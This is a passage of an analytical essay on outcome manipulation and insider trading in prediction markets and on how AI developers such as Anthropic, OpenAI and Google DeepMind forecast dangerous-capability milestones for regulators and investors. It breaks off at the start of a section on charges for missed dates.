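Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model a company market in which every trader can influence the project. Traders start with different opinions and receive some private information. Each chooses how many contracts to hold and how much effort to put into helping or harming the project. Each additional unit of effort costs a trader more than the last, and harming the project costs as much as helping it.

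The price reveals everyone's private information in this model, so traders bet only because their initial opinions differ. Those who bet on success help the project, and those who bet against it do harm. For traders whose caution doesn't depend on their wealth, the equations simplify to

cost of the last unit of effort = (trader's belief − price) / risk aversion

with a negative result meaning effort to harm. Manipulation therefore grows with disagreement, and cautious traders manipulate less because they place smaller bets.

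The table covers two equally cautious traders and assumes that the cost of each further unit of effort rises in proportion to the effort already made. The odds implied by the price are the geometric mean of the two traders' odds. For example, odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 give 1 to 3, or 25%.

| Optimist's belief | Pessimist's belief | Price | Units of help | Units of harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
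| 50% | 10% | 25% | 25 | 15 | 10 of help |
| 90% | 50% | 75% | 15 | 25 | 10 of harm |

In both cases, 30 of the 40 units of effort cancel out. The remaining 10 help the doubtful project in one case and harm the promising one in the other. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that with two such traders the net effect always moves the price towards 50% but never past it.

Sabotaging a real project is usually easier than helping it, so the harm could be worse than in the model. But the model leaves out wages and careers, which give most employees a reason to want their project to succeed. In Di and colleagues' model of Alice and Bob, such rewards kept both working hard.

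In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the price is still a sensible forecast because it reflects everyone's manipulation as well as their information. The company gets a good estimate of a project's chances, but the market itself has changed those chances. With other attitudes to risk, Ottaviani and Sørensen expect manipulation to bias the price as well.

### What company markets showed

*Corporate prediction markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2010) studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate. The markets forecast well despite having few traders, weak incentives and participants who might have had ulterior motives. At Ford, the markets' forecasts of weekly vehicle sales had a 25% lower mean squared error than those of the company's experts, though the difference could be luck (p = 0.104). Prices at all three companies were well calibrated, so events priced at 60 cents happened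 about 60% of the time. Marginal Revolution's summary of the study, *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), adds that the markets had some biases but still beat other forecasting methods.

Companies also use these markets to forecast product launch dates, where good calibration is less reassuring. If employees bet on a late launch and then delay it, the price will look accurate, as padded airline schedules did. The results show that company markets can be useful, but they don't rule out that traders changed some of the outcomes. Small prizes probably discouraged this, since few people would risk their job to win one by delaying a product.

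### Knowing, pushing and acting

People often confuse trading on inside knowledge with pushing the price or changing the outcome. Suppose an AI company secretly plans to release a model on Thursday, and a contract that pays if the model is out by Friday costs 30 cents.

| What the trader does | Effect on the price | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who knows the plan buys | Rises towards the truth | None |
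| An investor who wants the company to look slow sells | Falls away from the truth | None |
| A manager sells, then postpones the release | Falls, and turns out to be right | Delay |

The investor in this example expects to lose money, because better-informed traders can buy the contracts she sells too cheaply. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reviews earlier research that found little harm from such attempts to move prices. In laboratory markets other traders allowed for them, and in real markets their effects soon faded. In one model, a manipulator can make prices more accurate by giving informed traders more to win.

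Much of the older evidence on accuracy, however, comes from markets that limited bets. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, note that PredictIt, a US political market, capped a trader's stake at $3,500, whereas its newer competitor Kalshi has announced that it can handle single trades of up to $100 million. In their simulations, a large bettor with a biased view moved the price in proportion to her share of the money in the market. The price recovered more slowly when other traders followed it or were slow to learn, though real traders may behave differently from simulated ones. A trader who wants to influence a decision may also accept losses that would deter an ordinary speculator, a situation that Chen, Gao and colleagues analyse in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*.

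### Moving the Bitcoin price to win a bet

The best evidence that traders change outcomes for profit comes from a study by Dai, Jia and Yu, which first appeared in June 2026. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain, began offering contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. A new one opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August, each contract settled on a single closing price, which a service called Chainlink compiled from many exchanges. A trader could buy the contract and then buy Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to push up that price.

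Suppose a trader pays $1,000 for 10,000 contracts at 10 cents each. Just before the close, she buys $1 million of Bitcoin to push up the price and loses $500 when she sells it. If the push works, she collects $10,000 and makes $8,500. If it fails, she loses $1,500. She profits on average if more than 15% of her pushes succeed.

To look for such pushes, Dai and colleagues examined trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They compared 100 days before Polymarket offered any contracts of this kind with the first 56 days of the five-minute contract, and found three changes:

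- Net buying or selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%, relative to trading earlier in the same five minutes.
- The rise was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of contracts whose odds were still near even, where a small push could decide the result.
- Part of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, about a quarter of it in the near-even contracts and a tenth in the rest. There was no such reversal before the launch.

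They then flagged 1,613 five-minute periods, the 10% with the largest final burst of trading relative to typical trading earlier in the period. When the burst went against a favourite that the market gave at least a 90% chance, the favourite lost 34% of the time. Such favourites lost only 1% of the time in unflagged periods.

That comparison doesn't prove manipulation by itself. Real news in the last few seconds would also set off a burst of trading and make some favourites lose, and most of the price move hadn't reversed ten seconds later. Or traders may have been buying Bitcoin to hedge against losses on their contracts. Dai and colleagues reply that a trader has little left to hedge when the result is almost certain, and would normally hedge gradually.

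A better test came in August, when Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price. From 14 August the average covered the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as it had previously. News presumably kept arriving as before, but the bursts and reversals largely disappeared, which is hard to explain unless traders had been trying to move the settlement price.

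The study's estimates of who profited are less convincing, because it selected accounts partly by their profits. Dai and colleagues labelled as manipulators 821 accounts that had each traded in at least five flagged periods and made at least $2,000 from them. Together these accounts made $8.2 million in the flagged periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. When they applied the same test to the 79 days before the rule change, they found 921 accounts with profits of $7.4 million. Those accounts made only $8,000 in the 79 days after the change, but a group of merely lucky traders would also show large profits in the periods used to select them and very little later.

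Longer contracts were safer even before the rule change. Trading in the final seconds rose by only about 7% when Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled. Ordinary trading usually moves Bitcoin further from its starting price over fifteen minutes, so a push of the same size is less likely to change the result.

### A soldier, a search engine and a browser launch

Several cases from 2025 and 2026 involve people who allegedly knew the outcome, including some who worked on the event itself. Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, took part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He had bet on Maduro's ouster, according to ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026). He also helped plan the operation, according to Fisher's *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026). His bet gave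 him a reason to carry out his orders, but a soldier who had bet against the raid would have had a reason to make it fail. As of early December 2026, Van Dyke was due to stand trial in New York. The trial will have to address whether the contracts count as swaps, a type of financial contract that federal commodities law covers, according to Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026).

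In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, over bets on the company's list of the year's most popular searches. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reports that he bet on the singer d4vd, who later topped the list, when market prices implied that the chance of this was near zero. Prosecutors allege that he used confidential data, not that he changed the rankings. But Google compiles the list, so an employee with control over the method might have been able to change them.

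OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes WIRED. The company didn't reveal the employee's name or trades. Gizmodo reports that Unusual Whales, which tracks unusual trading, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and its video generator, Sora. Thirteen new accounts opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's web browser and bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

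These trades look like bets based on inside knowledge, although some of the accounts may have belonged to outsiders following rumours. But a company can easily move a launch by a day, and some of the people who know the date also set it.

### The rules by December 2026

According to Gizmodo, prediction markets at first indicated that they would welcome informed traders. By February 2026, Kalshi was punishing some of them, including an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast whom it fined $20,000 for insider trading (Roberts 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*).

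US law requires every contract on a regulated exchange to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, repeated this requirement for event contracts in 2026. The CFTC also sued Spagnuolo on the day prosecutors unsealed the criminal charges, according to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, points out that the authorities' legal theory covers ordinary business information as well as government secrets. If the courts accept that theory, it would probably cover an AI company's release dates.

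Spagnuolo has asked the court to dismiss the charges. His defence, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), is that he was only gambling. The case against him also depends on a duty he owed to his employer. That theory is harder to apply to a company that bets on its own plans, because a company can't steal its own information, though it could still break the law by manipulating the outcome.

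In October the CFTC sought White House approval for two new rules on gambling and prediction markets (Mamudi 2026, *CFTC proposes new rules to secure control over prediction markets*). Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the agency wanted to confirm that it, rather than the states, has exclusive authority over these markets.

Members of Congress had proposed several measures:

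- In June, Representative Bryan Steil introduced a bill to stop members of Congress from betting on public policy, according to PYMNTS's *Bill Introduced to Bar Insider Trading on Prediction Markets by Lawmakers* (2026).
- In November, Representatives Sean Casten and Ted Lieu introduced one to reward whistleblowers who report insider trading, as Bulusu (2026) describes in *US lawmakers introduce bill to crack down on insider trading*.

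In September, Alfred (2026) found in *Kalshi’s Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* that even safeguards the platforms supported had stalled.

### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

The main argument for letting insiders trade is that they often know things nobody else does. Traders gave the eventual winner of Google's rankings almost no chance, and the engineer's alleged bets would have moved the market price towards the truth. In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, Hanson (2007) argues that limits on insider trading may encourage investment but may also discourage companies from trying new ways to gather information, including prediction markets. He looks for rule changes that would allow both investment and such experiments.

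In the recent cases, though, the public gained little from the information. The new accounts that bet on OpenAI's browser gave other people at most 40 hours' notice of the launch. Insiders have a reason to hide what they know until they have bought all the contracts they want, because they profit only while the price is wrong. An accurate price can also do harm, since a sharp rise in the odds of Maduro's removal could have warned him of the raid.

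The insiders' profits come from other traders, who may leave or offer worse terms if they expect to lose. In the Bitcoin market, just before contracts with near-even odds closed, professional traders cut the number they offered near the current price by about 64% relative to other contracts. They feared people who could move the result, but they would have the same reason to avoid people who already knew it.

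The case for letting insiders bet is strongest when they can't affect the outcome, their employer agrees and the public benefits from knowing sooner. But inside a company, the people who know most about an outcome can usually affect it. Letting employees bet only on success would remove the reward for sabotage, but also any reward for warning that a project was in trouble. A low limit on bets seems better, because employees could still reveal bad news but would have little to gain by causing it.

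### Bets on AI milestones

The price in a market on whether a company will release a model by June is mostly a forecast of that company's decision. A market on test scores can have the same problem. If the company decides when to run the test and whether to publish the result, a low price may mean that its models are weak or that it is keeping a strong one secret.

A question about whether *any* company's model will pass a test is harder to manipulate. A single company can't guarantee that the answer is no, because a competitor may pass, but the leading company may still be able to make the answer yes. Using an independent evaluator and averaging over several tests would make the measurement harder to influence, much as Polymarket's average price did. A longer deadline helped with Bitcoin but may not help here, because a company can withhold a finished model for months.

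A company that expects to earn billions from a model is unlikely to delay it to win a few hundred thousand dollars, but an employee who sets the launch date or runs the tests might be tempted. This is a good reason to ban these employees from markets on their own work and to limit their colleagues to small bets.

However, a strict ban on trading by all employees has a drawback. A company that wanted its progress to look slower than it was could sell contracts at a loss to push the price down. Its staff would be the people most likely to recognise that the price was wrong, but the ban would stop them from correcting it.

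## What AI developers forecast for regulators, 2025 to 2026

A regulator can ask an AI company what it expects to build, whereas a market price gives only indirect evidence. The European Union has begun asking. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them from a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

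Developers can comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission offered signatories streamlined compliance (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

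### The estimate in Measure 1.1

A developer that follows the Code's safety chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each risk, it can define *systemic risk tiers*, which are levels of dangerous capability or risk with safeguards attached. Under Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The developer can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

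The estimate is for when the company will *have* the model, so a company can't delay that date by withholding a finished model.

Another loophole is that Measure 1.1 sets no limit on the width of a forecast range, and nobody pays a company more for a narrower one. Suppose a company privately believes it has a 70% chance of reaching the next cyber tier by the end of 2027. It could report exactly that, or it could report "some time between 2027 and 2032", which fits its belief and will probably turn out right but gives the regulator very little information.

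A company may also consider forecasts it makes jointly with other developers. A joint forecast could easily be more accurate than any single company's, but a company that just repeats the average doesn't share any of its private information.

The developer also writes the tiers and runs many of the tests that show whether a model has reached them. It doesn't have to give an estimate for a risk that it hasn't divided into tiers. Once a model has reached the top tier for a risk, the developer has nothing left to forecast for that risk unless it adds another tier.

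Signatories need to review their frameworks only once a year, unless they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate. Under the Code, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, also treats information about a company's future plans as "subject to change". This is reasonable because research plans change, but it gives a company a ready explanation for any forecast that fails.

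Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. EU confidentiality rules protect what they send, so the estimates can stay between the company and the regulator. Secrecy keeps the forecasts from making competitors race to catch up, but it also stops outsiders from checking the forecasts against what happens.

In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce with the signatories to help them apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises its July meeting and doesn't mention timeline estimates. Members discussed clauses that let a developer advance its models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office wants developers to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. If a developer relies on one, its timeline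 depends partly on what its rivals do, which makes its estimate harder to check.

### Published tiers, missing dates

AI companies could publish estimates of when their models will reach the next capability level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes a place for such estimates in its template for a framework. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish detailed capability levels, but their main public documents on these levels include no dates for reaching the next one.

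OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the public summary of the framework the company keeps under the Code. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of human control over a model. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI tests for this before deployment, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This is a cautious way to judge an existing model, but it doesn't tell a regulator when a future model might cross a threshold. The summary has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI is still studying, so OpenAI may not have to give the AI Office an estimate for that risk.

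Google DeepMind comes closer to forecasting in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which places an "alert threshold" just below each critical capability level. The company sets the threshold so that a model will trigger the alert if it or a successor might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. This is an undated forecast over a single testing cycle. If a model triggers the alert but still seems far from the critical level, the company may adjust the threshold.

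The company can recognise one of its critical levels only after a model has reached it. A model reaches the level for accelerating AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has made progress substantially faster. The company aims to inform governments once a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious risk to public safety that safeguards haven't dealt with. A regulator that relied on this notice would learn of the capability only after it had already sped up AI development.

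Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and other regulations. When it announced the framework, the company described its capability tiers, safeguards, protection against theft and plans for handling incidents, but mentioned no timelines. Anthropic also has a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under which it publishes a risk report, with redactions, every three to six months. One of the policy's thresholds depends explicitly on what the company expects to happen.

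Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, which makes any forecast about its thresholds hard to score. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) explains that an earlier wording of the AI research threshold could mean doubling either the pace of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April the company confirmed that it meant the pace of progress. A March forecast of when Anthropic would cross the threshold might have been right under only one of these readings.

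Developers may have left out dates partly because they didn't know them. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company admitted that it didn't have techniques for making such predictions confidently. By February 2026 it found it "increasingly difficult" even to rule out that an existing model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A company that struggles to judge its existing models is likely to make poor forecasts about future ones, even when it is honest.

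### What a misleading forecast could cost

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules for these models and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

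This is large enough to influence a company's behaviour, but it is hard to show that a forecast was misleading. Suppose a company gives a 20% chance of reaching a tier within a year and reaches it after four months. The forecast may still have been honest, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The Commission would probably need internal documents showing that the company didn't believe its own estimate or had left out something important. The clause on misleading information also applies more clearly to responses to a formal Commission request than to estimates submitted under a voluntary code.

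SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to forecast when dangerous capabilities will arrive. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban could apply to forecasts, but an honest mistake would fall under the exception.

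The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so the maximum would be less than a thousandth of 1% of that. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company of this size, bad publicity matters more than the fines.

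Unlike Ofgem's price controls, none of these laws contains a sharing rate or an extra payment that falls as a forecast gets worse. A developer faces no penalty for a vague or wrong forecast but, in theory, a large one for being caught in a lie. A cautious company will therefore prefer wide ranges and many caveats.

### An acceleration of 1.97

The best available check on a developer's account of itself comes from an outside evaluator who saw both Anthropic's public statement about how much AI is speeding up its research and the private figures.

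Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which the company can meet in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

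Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold each year, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold.

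Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of 15 July, but also considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

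This is weak evidence of deliberate shading, because a company that wanted to hide the figure probably wouldn't have given it to an evaluator that could publish its disagreement. But it shows how much a developer can reveal or conceal, without writing anything false, by choosing which side of a threshold to mention.

METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but used free access to Anthropic's models for much of its data analysis.

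METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| How METR measured the pace | Current rate relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
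| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. News reports can leave out these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier, although METR's comparison covered a longer period and tasks with clear answers.

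The cause of the acceleration is as uncertain as its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

To meet the policy's threshold, progress must be double Anthropic's fastest past sustained rate and also double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. If AI explains 80% of a doubling, Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without it. The doubled pace would then meet the first condition but not the second, because it is only about 1.7 times the rate without AI. Anthropic could therefore reasonably decide from the same data that it has or hasn't met the threshold, depending on how it estimates what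 progress would be if its researchers didn't use AI.

METR's work isn't quite the kind of reference forecast Ofgem needed, because it depends on data that Anthropic supplied and measures progress up to October without predicting what comes next. METR could publish its view of how fast Anthropic had been moving, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. According to Zinner, the withheld material included forecasts of how future models would perform, so the public still can't see how fast Anthropic expects to move.

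### What Anthropic told investors

During the same months, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its prospects to investors. It filed its prospectus (an S-1) on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice. Zinner compared the three versions.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors about acceleration |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
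| 2 November | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, and no longer stated that none of its current models exceeded it |

Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the technical report for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

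One good reason to let expectations count is that a company that waits for benchmark results, which measure past research, may introduce safeguards too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Even if progress slowed next year, nobody outside the company could show that the November judgement had been unreasonable.

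Securities law puts more pressure on such statements than AI law does. Since 1995, US law has shielded companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but this protection excludes initial public offerings. People who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Even then, courts often protect forecasts that come with specific warnings. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court also held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong, though the opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

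A company in this position has a strong reason to mention anything that could later look like a hidden risk. US courts have let investors sue over warnings that described a problem as only a possibility when it had already happened. This may be why Anthropic changed its statement that it might miss an acceleration to admit that it had missed one before. However, companies gain much more legally by listing risks than by estimating them. Anthropic could satisfy a cautious lawyer by writing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold, without giving a probability or a date.

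Investors and regulators may also want to hear different things. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using its AI to improve its AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An investor who believes in this plan would welcome a doubling in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz also finds that the filing plays down the danger from AI and mentions the risk to human survival only briefly.

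Under Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, meeting the threshold brings extra work. The company plans ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development and systematic checks on its models' behavior. It must also get outside review of any heavily redacted risk report covering models past the threshold. If it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. These duties give the company a reason to report slower progress to the public than to investors.

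Anthropic's statements roughly fit that pattern between August and November, when they went from "not yet by a factor of 2" to saying the threshold had already been met. But progress may really have sped up in the meantime, and METR published its findings five days before the second amendment. Anthropic also had a motive to overstate the acceleration. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and fast acceleration strengthens that argument. Because Anthropic had motives in both directions, an outsider wouldn't know which way to correct its statements for bias.

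Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the decision.

### Forecasts that have come due

Developers have made some dated forecasts outside these formal documents. Four of them show how difficult they are to score.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
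|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months | True for much of Anthropic's code by the deadline, but not for software in general |
| March 2025 | Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 | Depends on what counts as an intern |
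| November 2026 | Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet its AI research threshold | Anthropic declared the threshold met eight days later |

Amodei's forecast about code was wrong if he meant the whole software industry, as most listeners assumed. He later defended it as true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. But Anthropic decides how much of its own code AI writes, so it can partly choose whether the forecast comes true there. A company could also raise the percentage by having AI write code that nobody needs.

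Anthropic's forecast to the White House is unusually relevant because a developer gave it to a government that was asking for advice on AI policy. Anthropic defined powerful AI partly as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. That is more specific than most such forecasts, but people could still disagree about how many disciplines count as "most" and how to test whether a system matches a Nobel Prize winner.

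Altman openly acknowledged that OpenAI might miss its target. He also gave March 2028 as the date for a true automated AI researcher. OpenAI probably had an intern by September 2026 if the term means a system that can run experiments to a researcher's instructions and save the researcher time. It is much less clear whether OpenAI had one if an intern has to take an open question and produce trustworthy results, as a good human intern might. OpenAI didn't publish a test for either date, so it has a lot of freedom to decide when it has succeeded.

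Anthropic's statement to investors is the only forecast in the table that clearly came true, but it is also the least informative, because the company set the threshold, collected the data, made the forecast and declared that it had come true. Anthropic may have been close to a decision when it wrote "imminently", in which case it was announcing a plan rather than making a forecast.

Even three forecasts with clear outcomes would be a small record. Suppose an honest, well-calibrated developer gives each of three independent events an 80% chance. All three will happen about 51% of the time. A developer whose forecasts come true only half the time will get all three right 12.5% of the time, so a perfect record is about four times as likely from the better forecaster. A record with one miss barely distinguishes the two, because the better forecaster gets exactly two right 38.4% of the time and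 the worse one 37.5%.

Real AI forecasts provide less evidence than this because most come without probabilities and they depend on the same pace of progress. If progress is faster than expected, several optimistic forecasts will come true together, which is closer to one success than to several. Companies also choose which forecasts to publish.

The record so far is most useful for checking whether developers make forecasts that could be proved wrong. It can't distinguish a company that predicts its progress well from one that sets an easy target and arranges to meet it, as airlines did by lengthening their schedules. The estimates under the EU Code could eventually form a better record, because they include assumptions and cover several companies, but for now only the AI Office can check them against results.

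## How a regulator could get truthful AI projections

A regulator could get better estimates than the EU Code does. The method depends on what a developer gains by naming one date instead of another and how much the developer controls the actual date.

### What a developer gains from a date

An AI company that forecasts a later date for powerful AI may face lighter rules, or the same rules later, and gives its rivals less reason to hurry. Forecasting an earlier date can attract investors, staff and customers, and it makes a call for legislation sound more urgent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, AI has gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His argument for legislation is stronger if powerful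 AI is close.

These motives change with politics. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January. A developer gains little from forecasting a late date when no new law is coming, but much more when legislators are deciding how strict to be.

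In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of developers and governments, and proposes principles for legislation. White (2026), writing to British MPs on Anthropic's behalf, says one of these principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Every company close to the limit would have a reason to underestimate its own pace, including Anthropic, which proposed the limit.

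A developer can also move the milestone to fit its forecast, in at least four ways:

| What the developer does | What the regulator sees | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | The tier arrives on the reported date | Shortened safety tests |
| Delays | The tier arrives on the reported date | Idle computing power or a paused training run |
| Hides a finished model | No arrival yet | Staff already using the model |
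| Redefines the tier | No arrival yet | Earlier drafts of the definition |

### When two audiences keep a developer honest

Investors like early dates and regulators may punish them, so a company has opposing motives, which sometimes cancel out. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons worked out when they do. Their model covers claims that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check.

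Suppose a company's progress is either fast or slow, and only the company knows which. The company gains if investors believe its progress is fast, and also if the regulator believes its progress is slow.

| True pace | Gain if investors believe "fast" | Gain if the regulator believes "slow" | What the company says in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 3 | Fast |
| Slow | 2 | 3 | Slow |

If the company could speak to each audience privately, it would tell investors "fast" and the regulator "slow" regardless of the truth, and neither would have any reason to believe it. In public it has to tell both the same thing, and with these numbers it does best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this effect mutual discipline.

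It works only because a slow company gains less from investors' belief, since it will soon have to show them results. If a slow company also gained 5 from investors, it would always say "fast" in public, and the statement would be uninformative. Opposed audiences therefore keep a developer honest only if investors matter more when progress is fast and the regulator matters more when it is slow.

A company may also be less candid with a regulator if others will hear what it says. A company with a surprisingly strong model might willingly tell a regulator in confidence, for instance to get help protecting the model from theft, but might say nothing if rivals would also hear and start racing. Confidentiality, as under the EU Code, avoids this problem but lets a company tell investors something different.

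Developers can do that without lying, by using different definitions or levels of detail for each audience, as when Anthropic's public and private risk reports worded the same acceleration differently. Brinsa treats that gap in wording as more newsworthy than the acceleration itself. A regulator could close much of the gap by asking for any projection the company shows its board, lenders or investors, in the form they saw. The company could respond by making every version vague, so the regulator would also have to specify a format, such as the chance of reaching the tier by each of several dates.

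### What a charge for missed dates would do

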